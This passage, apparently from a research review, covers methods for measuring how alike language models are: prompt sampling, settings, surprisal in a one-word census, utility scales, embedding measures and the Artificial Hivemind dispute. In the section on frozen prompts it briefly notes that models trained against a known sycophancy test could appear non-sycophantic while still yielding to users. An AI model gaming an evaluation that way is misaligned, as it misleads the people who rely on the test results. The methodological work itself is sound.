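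Each new prompt uses calls that could have gone to repeating an old one. To see which is worth more, suppose a battery measures how often a model refuses borderline requests, using P prompts with S samples of each. The variance of the measured rate, which shows how far it is likely to stray from the true one, is:

variance = (between-prompt variance ÷ P) + (within-prompt variance ÷ (P × S))

Between-prompt variance reflects how much the refusal rate differs from one prompt to another. Within-prompt variance reflects how much the responses to a single prompt differ. Say the model refuses 40% of the time overall, and its rates on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The between-prompt variance is then 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome at 40% is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which leaves 0.20 within prompts. Here is what 800 calls can buy:

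| Prompts × samples | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part | Variance | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 40 | 0.00200 | 0.00025 | 0.00225 | ±9.3 points |
| 100 × 8 | 0.00040 | 0.00025 | 0.00065 | ±5.0 points |
| 400 × 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00025 | 0.00035 | ±3.7 points |
| 800 × 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 | 0.00030 | ±3.4 points |

The within-prompt part of the variance depends only on the total number of calls, so it is the same in every row. Only adding prompts can reduce the between-prompt part. With 100 prompts, even unlimited sampling would leave a variance of 0.0004, which is higher than the variance with 400 prompts sampled twice each.

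Measurements on capability tests also favour new prompts over repetition. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for new questions first and then new wordings. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that the share of variance that lies between prompts (the intraclass correlation) was 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. In the refusal example this share is only 0.04/0.24, or 0.17, so repetition would have reduced error even less on the coding benchmark.

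The same formula shows that adding a new situation reduces the variance more than adding a paraphrase. Suppose that 0.03 of the between-prompt variance comes from the situation and 0.01 from the wording. Then 100 situations in four wordings, sampled twice, give a variance of 0.03/100 + 0.01/400 + 0.20/800 = 0.000575. With the same number of calls, 400 different situations give 0.00035. Most items should therefore be new situations, with the phrasing varied from one to the next. Giving a smaller subset in several wordings is enough to measure how much wording matters.

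Repeated samples are still necessary for some purposes, such as measuring similarity within a model. They also help avoid mistaking identical models for different ones. If two models each answer "warn" half the time and "stay silent" half the time, single answers from the two will match only 50% of the time, although the models behave identically. Repeated samples would show that each model also matches itself only 50% of the time. Rare behaviour requires more samples. If a model does something in 5% of its responses to a prompt, eight samples have a 34% chance of including it at least once, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 59. Finally, agent tasks can take so long to build that the only practical choice is to run 20 of them many times.

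Two samples per prompt, with more for a subset, is a reasonable starting point. A small pilot can then estimate the actual variances. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), on audits of brand recommendations, uses these estimates to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

Repeating a prompt adds almost no information when the answers barely vary. Didenko and colleagues ran most models 30 times per scenario at temperature 0 and got nearly identical answers each time, so they averaged the runs for each scenario. Counting every run as independent would have turned 225 observations into 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

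### Settings to fix, vary and record

Researchers can use the same value of a setting for every model, which limits their conclusions to that value, or test several values on every model, which multiplies the number of model calls. They should avoid letting a setting differ between models unnoticed.

The language of a prompt can change how models answer. When Parikh asked models for a word in 44 languages, they settled on a favourite in each, but it was "serendipity" only in English, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. Comparing one model's English answers with another's Japanese answers would miss this agreement. Language can also affect pressure tests. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model gave way to users more in English than in Chinese or Japanese, although it was most competent in English.

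Temperature 0 isn't a safe default, because it hides the spread of a model's answers and doesn't guarantee identical output. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different responses.

| Setting | What to do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) | Use the same one for every model, or none | The full text |
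| Temperature | Request the same value above 0, and try 0 on a subset | The value requested, and whether the provider applies it |
| Reasoning mode | Switch it off where possible, and test both modes on models that allow it | The mode, the effort level and the limit on response length |
| Language | Compare models within one language, then repeat in others | The language and who translated the items |
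| Serving provider | Use one provider per model throughout | The provider, the exact model version and any compression |
| Tools | Use the same harness and permissions | The harness version and the full command log |
| Date | Run the whole panel within a short period | The date of every response |

Some settings interact. In the tag-question study, Parikh had to raise the response limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens for reasoning models because they were reaching the lower limit before they answered. The date of each run matters because providers update models and change default settings without notice, so a later run under the same model name may test a different model or use different settings.

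### Frozen prompts and fresh ones

Parikh publishes the assays' prompts and transcripts and keeps the prompts unchanged so that other researchers can check the results and give the same test to future models. But published prompts can enter training data, as Parikh acknowledges. Didenko and colleagues note that other researchers have already documented this for a standard personality inventory and a questionnaire on values.

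Leaked prompts could create a false trend. If several developers trained on the same published items with the same sample answers, their models would become more similar on those items and perhaps nowhere else. Developers might also train against a known test. Parikh warns that if a sycophancy test always uses the same phrase, such as "right?", models could appear to have stopped being sycophantic while still giving way to a user who sounds unsure.

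Keeping the prompts private reduces the risk of leakage, but outsiders then can't check them, and anyone who runs them through a company's servers gives that company a copy. Writing new prompts for each round avoids most leakage, but a change in similarity between rounds may then come from the prompts rather than the models.

A battery can combine a fixed public set of prompts with a fresh set for each round, written to the same rules. Researchers should give the fresh set to both the older and the newer models. Suppose agreement on the public prompts rises from 60% among the older models to 70% among the newer ones, but only from 61% to 62% on the fresh prompts. Most of the rise on the public prompts then probably comes from exposure to them during training. If agreement on the fresh prompts also rises by ten points, such exposure is an unlikely explanation.

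This works only while the older models remain available. When Parikh wrote six further scenes for the conduct study, six of the original 60 models could not be run on them. A researcher can limit such losses by writing several batches of items at the start, running all of them on each model when it comes out, and publishing one batch at a time.

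## How are answers turned into a measure of similarity?

How researchers measure the similarity between models' answers depends on the kind of answer. They can score two one-word replies as matching or not. They can use a long series of choices between pairs of options to infer each model's ranking of those options, then correlate the rankings. Essays are harder to compare because two essays can reach the same conclusion without sharing a sentence.

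### One-word choices

For discrete choices, the most direct measure is the chance that an answer from one model matches an answer from another. But a panel of 105 models has 5,460 pairs, so in the One-Word Census Parikh compares each model with all the others at once. The census has 96 prompts. Ninety-five name a category, such as "Name a tree", and the last is "Pick a word". Parikh gave each model every prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation with no system prompt. A program then reduced every reply to a single lower-case word, turning "A common color is blue." into "blue", and merged plurals and spelling variants. This left 78,348 valid answers.

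Each answer gets a score called surprisal, which is high if the other models rarely give that answer:

surprisal = −log₂ [(times the other models gave this answer + 1) ÷ (total answers from the other models + number of distinct answers)]

The score is "leave-one-out", meaning that each model is compared with a total that excludes its own answers. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave.

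The panel gave 816 answers to "Pick a word", with 122 distinct words among them. "Serendipity" came up 372 times and "lantern" 24 times. Suppose that one model answered "serendipity" seven times and "lantern" once. The other models then gave 808 answers, of which 365 were "serendipity" and 23 were "lantern":

- serendipity: −log₂ (366 ÷ 930) = 1.35 bits
- lantern: −log₂ (24 ÷ 930) = 5.28 bits

Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models. This model's average for the prompt is 1.84 bits, and its overall score is the average over all its answers to the 96 prompts. Overall scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist model, to 5.30 for Phi-4. Hermes 4 70B had the second-highest score, 3.68. Differences between neighbouring ranks mean little because the confidence intervals overlap.

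Surprisal compares a model with the crowd, so it can't show which models resemble each other. Two models could both score 3 bits without sharing any unusual answers. Parikh also looked for pairs that shared more rare answers than expected, given how often each model avoids the most common answer and how far from it the model tends to go. No pair passed this test, though a test with 96 prompts has little power. Models did tend to resemble others in their family. Of the 93 models with a relative in the panel, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with about 43 expected.

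### What the models chose

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers given. For deserts, "Sahara" made up 99%. The most common answer made up 58% in the median category. The least concentrated category was virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23%. The answer to "Pick a word" was "serendipity" 46% of the time, even though any English word was allowed.

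Small or obscure models don't cause the concentration, because answers from the 87 models from major laboratories were slightly more concentrated than those from the full panel. The models also weren't just repeating common words. In only 14 categories was the modal answer also the one that appears most often in ordinary text, among the answers given. If models had drawn from those same answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answer would have averaged 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%.

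Models that avoid the most common answer usually choose the same runner-up. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", and "Tesla" made up 95% of the inventor answers other than "Edison". A researcher who counted only the most common answers would overestimate how independent the other models are. Asking for originality doesn't prevent this agreement. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

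To see whether people are just as predictable, Parikh compared the models' answers with published norms in which American students had listed members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first responses in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses. "Oak" was the first tree listed by 31% of the students. "Orange" was the first fruit listed by 14% of them, but it appeared only 3 times in 828 answers from models.

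The comparison is loose because the students were writing long lists, around 2004, and the shared categories tend to have an obvious leading example. Pooling eight answers from each model but one from each student could also distort the result, but the gap remained when Parikh gave each model a single vote, at 75% against 34% in the 14 categories with full data. In one of the two exceptions, the country category, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived, which shows that a population can agree for a local reason unrelated to how varied its thinking is.

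### How far the census depends on its set-up

The agreement persists without the one-word rule. "Oak" still led about 95% of the replies, and the share for "rose" fell only from 93% to 85%. The rule does favour people known by a single name. The most common painter was Picasso with the rule and Vincent van Gogh without it. Small changes in the category's name can matter more. "Diamond" made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when Parikh asked for "a precious stone".

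The temperature-0 run, which brought Phi-4 closer to the other models, lowered the community-tuned WizardLM-2 even more, from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score in the panel. Claude Fable 5 stayed about half a bit above Claude Sonnet 5 because it has unusual favourites as well as a wide spread. But only 58 of the 105 services applied the setting. For the other 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the run was a repeat of the original. Scoring only a model's most frequent answer in each category is an alternative that works for every model, and the resulting ranking correlates 0.90 with the original.

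Default settings also affect the scores. In the 25 models where Parikh could switch off reasoning, doing so raised average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. Some of the conformity that users see therefore comes from how companies serve the models.

Whether the full panel shows a trend across releases depends on the correction for model tier. Across 58 models from six major developers, surprisal had a correlation of −0.27 with release order (p = 0.042), but within tiers the correlation shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42). It was strongly negative for some model lines, such as Gemini's Flash models (−0.89), but positive for Claude's flagships (0.40). Without Claude, the overall correlation was −0.40, but Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the data.

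Parikh also tested open models at successive stages of training. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 5.88 bits as a base model, 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.18 after preference training and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. Part of the first drop reflects the model learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also looked at the probabilities that base models gave to the panel's top answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This supports the view of Fortier and colleagues that fine-tuning amplifies existing preferences, but "serendipity" is an exception. The OLMo base model never gave it in 199 answers, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, given 27 times out of 198. Later stages cut its share to 2%.

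One-word answers don't capture tone, argument or how a model behaves over a conversation, and the prompts measure only what is typical in English. The prompts also don't test what a model would choose when something is at stake.

### Preferences on a common scale

To compare preferences, researchers can ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and then work out a scale that explains the choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out order effects.

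Models don't always make the same choice twice, so the scale has to allow for noise. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of an outcome, meaning how much the model values it, varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two averages into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.2, and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(0.8 ÷ 1), so the model should choose x about 79% of the time. If the averages were equal, it would choose x half the time.

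Software then searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the model's choices. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, the software asks the model about only some of them. It concentrates on outcomes that have appeared in few comparisons and on pairs whose utilities look close, since the model's answers there are hardest to predict.

The result is a list of 500 average utilities for each model. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) standardises utilities before comparing their values. If one model's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0 and −1, and another's are 4, 2 and 0, the two models have the same preferences, and the Pearson correlation between the lists is 1. Cosine similarity, the measure Mazeika and colleagues name, is only 0.63 unless the researcher first shifts each list to an average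 of zero.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU scores had more similar utilities. They call this "utility convergence" and hypothesise that overlapping pretraining data causes it. They compared weaker and stronger models at one point in time, so the pattern does not by itself show a trend across releases.

It may also be partly a result of noise. Random error lowers the correlation between two measurements:

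observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The reliability of a scale is the correlation between two separate measurements of it. Suppose the true correlation between any two models is 0.8. If two weak models each have a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation will be 0.40. If two strong models each have a reliability of 0.95, it will be 0.76. The strong pair would look almost twice as similar, even though both pairs share values to the same degree. This may be happening here, because Mazeika and colleagues also found that weaker models choose less consistently and fit the scale less well. Measuring every model's scale twice would show how much of the rise in similarity comes from noise.

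The choice of outcomes also affects the correlation. The list includes an asteroid devastating the Earth, which almost any competent model would rank below receiving a kayak, and a few such items can raise the correlation considerably. Shared common sense can't fully explain the similarity, though, because most of the models also clustered together when Mazeika and colleagues tested them separately on 150 proposals for American policy, where opinion is divided.

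### Do forced choices reveal preferences?

Critics object that a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. In one of Mazeika and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on similar questions with rating scales. The model valued lives in some countries above others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but consistently rated them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral option.

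Neutral answers are common in other models too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked for their preferences, and between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. For models near the top of that range, a utility scale built from forced choices would reflect almost entirely how they break ties. If models break ties in similar ways, their scales will correlate, and they will appear to be converging even if they don't share preferences.

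Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the scale depends on how the questions are asked. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated. These checks suggest that wording has little effect, at least for these two related models, but they did not test the effect of forcing a choice.

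Later data suggest that the tie-breaks are at least systematic. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models on religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted scales predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, which would be impossible if the models were picking at random. Parikh also cites a values dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, the organisation that led *Utility Engineering*, as finding that models produce almost identical rankings. The dashboard also uses forced choices, so its results can't settle the objection to forced choices.

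It seems best to treat forced-choice utilities as a measure of which way models lean when they have to choose. A battery should repeat some of the questions with a neutral option and report how often each model takes it. If two models both decline to rank lives by nationality, a forced choice would hide that important similarity.

Such leanings may not carry over into other behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. A model's preferences also change with the persona it is assigned. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, utilities under an "evil" persona were negatively correlated with those under several other personas.

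### Comparing whole texts

Most responses to users are several paragraphs long, and researchers usually compare them by embedding similarity. A model called an encoder turns each response into an embedding, or vector of numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with related meanings. The researcher then computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

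For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Averaging the cosine over many pairs of responses, one from each model, gives the similarity of the two models.

The weakness is that developers train encoders mainly for search, to find texts on the same topic. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always share a topic, so their cosine starts high, and researchers dispute whether even 0.8 should count as agreement. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models explained what a linear graph is (a set of points joined in a line). One correctly wrote that each end point has one connection. The other wrote that every point has two, which is false and contradicts its own example.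 The first response was also far longer. The cosine was 0.852, but people rated the pair 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

To find out how typical this is, Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of responses from Infinity-Chat, with three ratings for each pair. The raters first judged overall similarity. A day later they separately rated similarity in meaning (what the responses say) and in form (how they are written). Qiu and colleagues then compared the ratings with 25 automatic measures, ranging from word overlap to punctuation.

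One of the 25, InfoMatch, uses the same encoder as their embedding measure but compares sentences. For each sentence in response A, it finds the most similar sentence in B and averages these best cosines. It then does the same from B to A and combines the two averages:

InfoMatch = 2 × (A-to-B average) × (B-to-A average) ÷ (sum of the two averages)

Suppose A has two sentences, each with a close match in B (a cosine of 0.9), and B has two more sentences whose best matches in A have a cosine of only 0.4. The A-to-B average is 0.9. The extra sentences in B lower the B-to-A average to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.65, which lowers InfoMatch to 0.75.

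| Measure | Correlation with human ratings of meaning | Correlation with human ratings of form |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.417 | 0.140 (not significant) |
| InfoMatch | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| BLEU (overlap in words and short phrases) | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| Whether both responses use lists | 0.161 (not significant) | 0.590 |

Embedding similarity measures almost nothing about form. Its disadvantage on meaning is less certain. The 95% intervals overlap, at 0.22 to 0.59 for embeddings and 0.46 to 0.72 for InfoMatch, but both measures were tested on the same 90 pairs, so a direct test of the difference would be more informative. The raters also disagreed about meaning, with an average correlation of only 0.445 between any two raters' scores, which limits how well any automatic measure could do. Still, counting shared phrases did at least as well as a large encoder.

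### What models share and where they differ

Qiu and colleagues then applied the 25 measures to 18 models, using 279 open-ended prompts and at least 30 responses per model to each. Raw scores on different measures aren't comparable, so they converted each one to a distance and placed it on a common scale:

N = (random distance − distance between models) ÷ (random distance − distance within a model)

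The random distance is measured between pairs of responses drawn from any prompts and models. N is 1 if two models differ from each other no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. For embeddings, the distance was 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so N = (0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905.

| Measure | N |
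|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.905 |
| InfoMatch | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.700 |
| Response length | 0.433 |
| BLEU | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.242 |
| Stock openings, such as "Great question!" | 0.115 |
| Stock closings, such as "I hope this helps" | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The pattern supports this, but the top figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so their embeddings are far apart, and almost any two answers to the same question will look close by comparison. In raw distance, responses from two different models were still 74% further apart than two responses from one model. Qiu and colleagues advise using N only to rank the measures.

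The choice of measure can determine whether models appear to be converging or diverging. In five families of open models, the embedding distance between models fell by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026, which looks like convergence. Over the same period, the InfoMatch distance rose by 9.6% and the distance for stock closings rose by 169%. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly between models, 14 showed the models moving apart. Individual models did become more repetitive, with the distance between a model's own answers falling on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. All 18 models were fairly small or inexpensive, so the largest models may behave differently.

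Training also appears to affect long answers differently from the one-word answers in the census. Qiu and colleagues compared two open models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, at each stage of training. The embedding distance between their long answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training, and finer measures of content also showed the models becoming more similar. On one-word answers, the same models changed little after fine-tuning, and Tülu moved slightly away from the panel. Preference training may affect how models develop an answer more than which single word they give, but two models are too few to be sure.

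### Extracting facts and using judges

Another way to compare long texts is to extract items that a program can match exactly. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to list 200 dates in world history. "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima" share few words, but their date identifies them as the same event. Across about 300 lists, two ChatGPT lists had an average of 18 events in common out of 100, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list had 14. ChatGPT was therefore nearly as close to Gemini as to itself, though neither overlap was large. Kayser-Bril also read the lists and found events that all the models left out, which a score of shared events would miss. For example, no list included the fall of Angkor, although the fall of Rome appeared hundreds of times.

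Most kinds of text contain nothing as easy to compare as a date. If two models advise someone about helping to pay for a partner's house, an LLM judge can tell whether they recommend the same thing, but a simple program can't. The judge can either read both responses and decide whether they agree, or label each response separately, as in the low-cost assays, and a program can then compare the labels. The second method is easier to check, because a person can look at one response and see whether its label is right. Qiu and colleagues used a judge in this way to detect stock openings and closings.

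A judge's mistakes directly affect the similarity score. If a judge recognises 95% of real matches but also calls 15% of different answers the same, then for two models that truly agree on 40% of items it will report 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 47% agreement. A newer pair of models might also agree on 40% of items, but write in such a similar polished style that the judge mistakes 30% of different answers for matches. The reported agreement would then rise to 56%, and the researcher would see convergence even though true agreement hadn't changed.

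Judges also have preferences about content. Parikh cites Jiang and colleagues as showing that LLM judges prefer modal outputs. This matters most when researchers use a judge to remove bad responses before measuring similarity. Suppose that 80% of each model's responses give the same modal answer and the rest are all different. A response from one model will match a response from another 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If the judge rejects half of the unusual responses as low quality, 90 of every 100 responses remain, 80 of them modal, and the match rate rises to 79%.

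Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model to filter out irrelevant or broken responses, and three of the models they tested were also Qwen models. The filter removed about 1% to 2% of responses from those three and less than 4% from most of the others, so it could hardly have changed the main results. It removed up to 24% of responses from base models, where a biased filter could distort the results more.

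Researchers can reduce these problems by hiding which model wrote each response, using judges from several developers, and publishing results with and without filtering. When they check a judge against human labels, they should include pairs of unusual answers, because a preference for the most common answer would do the most harm there.

A broad battery will need several of these measures. For questions with a right answer, researchers also have to correct for the agreement that arises simply because accurate models give the same correct answers.

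| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matching answers | How often do two models make the same choice? | How close the non-matching answers are |
| Surprisal | How unusual are a model's choices in this panel? | Which other models it resembles |
| Correlation of utilities | Do two models lean the same way when they have to choose? | Indifference, and what the models do in practice |
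| Embedding similarity | Are two responses about the same things? | Contradictions, and nearly all of form |
| InfoMatch | Does each response cover the other's points? | Order, layout and tone |
| BLEU | Do two responses use the same phrases? | The same idea in different words |
| Length, lists, headers, openings and closings | Do two responses look alike? | What they say |
| Extracted facts, such as dates | Do two responses mention the same things? | How they describe them |
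| Labels from an LLM judge | Do two responses give the same advice, or refuse in the same way? | Anything the labels don't cover |

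## How much similarity should be expected anyway?

Each of these measures gives a number, but the number means little until a researcher compares it with a null, or expected level of similarity. Suppose that two models' responses have an average cosine of 0.80. As with Cohen's kappa, a researcher can ask how far the models have moved from the null towards perfect similarity:

excess similarity = (observed similarity − null) ÷ (1 − null)

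A dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* provides two possible nulls. The first, 0.11, is the typical similarity of responses to unrelated prompts. The second, 0.71, is the typical similarity of different ideas in response to the same prompt. If the observed similarity is 0.80, the first null gives an excess of 0.69 ÷ 0.89, or 0.78, and the models look very alike. The second gives an excess of 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or 0.31.

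### The Artificial Hivemind results

Jiang and colleagues took 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, their collection of open-ended user prompts, and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. They set the temperature to 1 and sampled each token only from the most probable ones that together make up 90% of the probability (top-p 0.9). They compared the responses using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

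Jiang and colleagues found that individual models often gave similar responses when sampled repeatedly on the same prompt. The average cosine similarity between responses was above 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt combinations, whereas responses to different prompts, which served as the null, typically had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. With min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8.

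To see whether different models also resembled one another, they pooled the 1,250 responses that 25 models gave to each prompt, found the 50 that were most alike, and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. On average they came from about eight models, and for some prompts from more than ten.

Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted embeddings of the responses in two dimensions, using principal component analysis to keep as much of the variation as possible. They reported that the responses formed just two primary clusters, one with the metaphor "time is a river" and the other with "time is a weaver".

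### The re-analysis

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. They also collected 9,000 new metaphors on 12 topics from 15 mostly newer models. The basic measurement held up in the new data, where the average cosine similarity within a model was 0.805, but they question whether a figure like that is high.

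They reproduced the original null and got a median cosine of about 0.11. Against that null, as against the random pairs that Qiu and colleagues used, almost any two answers to the same question look close. They argue that a fairer null is the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief.

They estimated this null in two ways. For 50 prompts, they clustered the responses by their embeddings and compared responses from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea in each of 100 responses per prompt, then compared responses with different labels.

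| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 20% |

A cosine above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea, but some excess similarity remains. Under min-p sampling, 61.2% of pairs passed 0.8, which is 1.9 times the share for pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times the share for pairs with different labels.

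The higher ratio is probably closer to the truth, because clustering by embeddings can split one idea into several groups when the wording differs. Two river metaphors in different groups would then count as different ideas and raise the null. The labels avoid this problem, but they cover fewer prompts and depend on one model's judgement.

We can use these figures to estimate how much repetition there is. If every pair sharing an idea passed 0.8, and 20% of the pairs with different ideas did too, then at least (61.2 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or about 52%, of all pairs would have to share an idea for 61.2% to pass. Using 32% instead of 20% gives a minimum of 43%. This estimate is rough, because different ideas from one model may resemble each other more than different ideas from two models. Still, it suggests that a lot of repetition remains under the stricter null.

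The ratios of 1.9 and 3.1 may mostly reflect models repeating themselves rather than agreeing with each other. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) describes the min-p figures as comparisons of responses from the same model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues measured their null on responses pooled from 43 models.

### One river or two clusters?

Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the two-cluster claim. In their data, a two-dimensional plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, so two groups in such a plot could easily contain many smaller ones. They then had Claude Fable 5 label what each response compared time to, which was sometimes several things. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 time metaphors, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original data, a river appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in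 3.3%.

They conclude that the responses have one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones. This seems right, but that distribution makes the metaphors look more alike. If 90.2% of responses mention a river, two drawn at random will both mention one about 81% of the time. If the responses were split evenly between two ideas, two drawn at random would match only half the time.

The example is also unusually favourable to the hivemind claim. Of the 12 topics, time had the least varied responses within a model, and the third least varied when all the models' responses were pooled.

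Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, since min-p sampling hadn't solved the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues think the long tail affects the choice of remedy, because if the rarer ideas already appear, better prompts might bring them out. Across the 12 topics, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. But they didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas, and they left more responses that the labeller couldn't classify, so the evidence only partly supports prompting.

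Schaeffer and colleagues say that they "do not resolve whether the Artificial Hivemind is real". The crucial missing evidence is what people would write. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human metaphors for time might be just as concentrated as the models'.

Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate reply. In an October 6, 2026 revision of their paper, they describe two visually prominent regions, a main one for rivers and a secondary one for weavers. They also say that random pairs are not a matched baseline. Both changes address points in the re-analysis, but it isn't clear whether the re-analysis prompted them.

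### Which null answers which question?

The dispute so far concerns two nulls, but a researcher could also shuffle the model labels, run one model repeatedly, or collect human answers.

Shuffling labels tests whether two models' responses can be told apart. The researcher pools the responses, reassigns the model names at random, and recalculates the similarity between the two groups. Doing this a thousand times shows the range of similarity to expect if the models were interchangeable. If the real similarity is lower than nearly all the shuffled figures, the models are distinguishable.

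Schaeffer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the count of eight models. If all 25 models were interchangeable, a random 50 of the 1,250 responses would leave out any given model with a probability of about 0.125. The expected number of models is then:

25 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 22

The observed eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models are far from interchangeable. The comparison is rough because the 50 most similar responses aren't a random sample. Models can also be easy to tell apart even when they agree on substance. If two models always compare time to a river, but one writes a single sentence and the other a bulleted list, shuffling would still separate them perfectly.

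The similarity between repeated runs of one model is usually an upper limit on the similarity to expect between different models. Davey and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.857 between two responses from the same model and 0.750 between responses from different models. A user would therefore get more variety by switching models than by asking the same one again.

| Null | Question it answers | Main weakness |
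|---|---|---|
| Responses to unrelated prompts | Are two responses more alike than two arbitrary texts? | Almost any pair of relevant answers passes |
| Different ideas on the same prompt | Are responses more alike than two distinct answers would be? | Includes any style that all the models share |
| Shuffled model labels | Does it matter which model wrote the response? | Detects differences in style that may not matter |
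| Repeated runs of one model | Does a second model add more variety than a second run? | Depends on how repetitive the first model is |
| Human answers | Are models more alike than people are? | People are hard to match with models |

Unrelated prompts are useful mainly for checking that the measure works. A researcher needs the different-idea null to claim that models think alike, and a comparison with human answers to claim that models narrow human culture.

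Researchers should also calculate the null separately for each prompt. With the cluster method, the typical cosine between different ideas was above 0.7 for 30 of the 50 prompts and lower for the rest. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would therefore make models look more alike on some prompts only because acceptable answers to them have more in common.

### People and models on creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett compared people and models in a study later published in a journal as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). They chose creativity tests because the answers are short lists, which makes it easier to separate content from writing style. They joined each person's or model's answers to a task into one text, computed its embedding, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) to everyone else's. A higher average distance means more variety.

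| Test | Task | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | List creative uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | Start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind | 0.534 | 0.835 |
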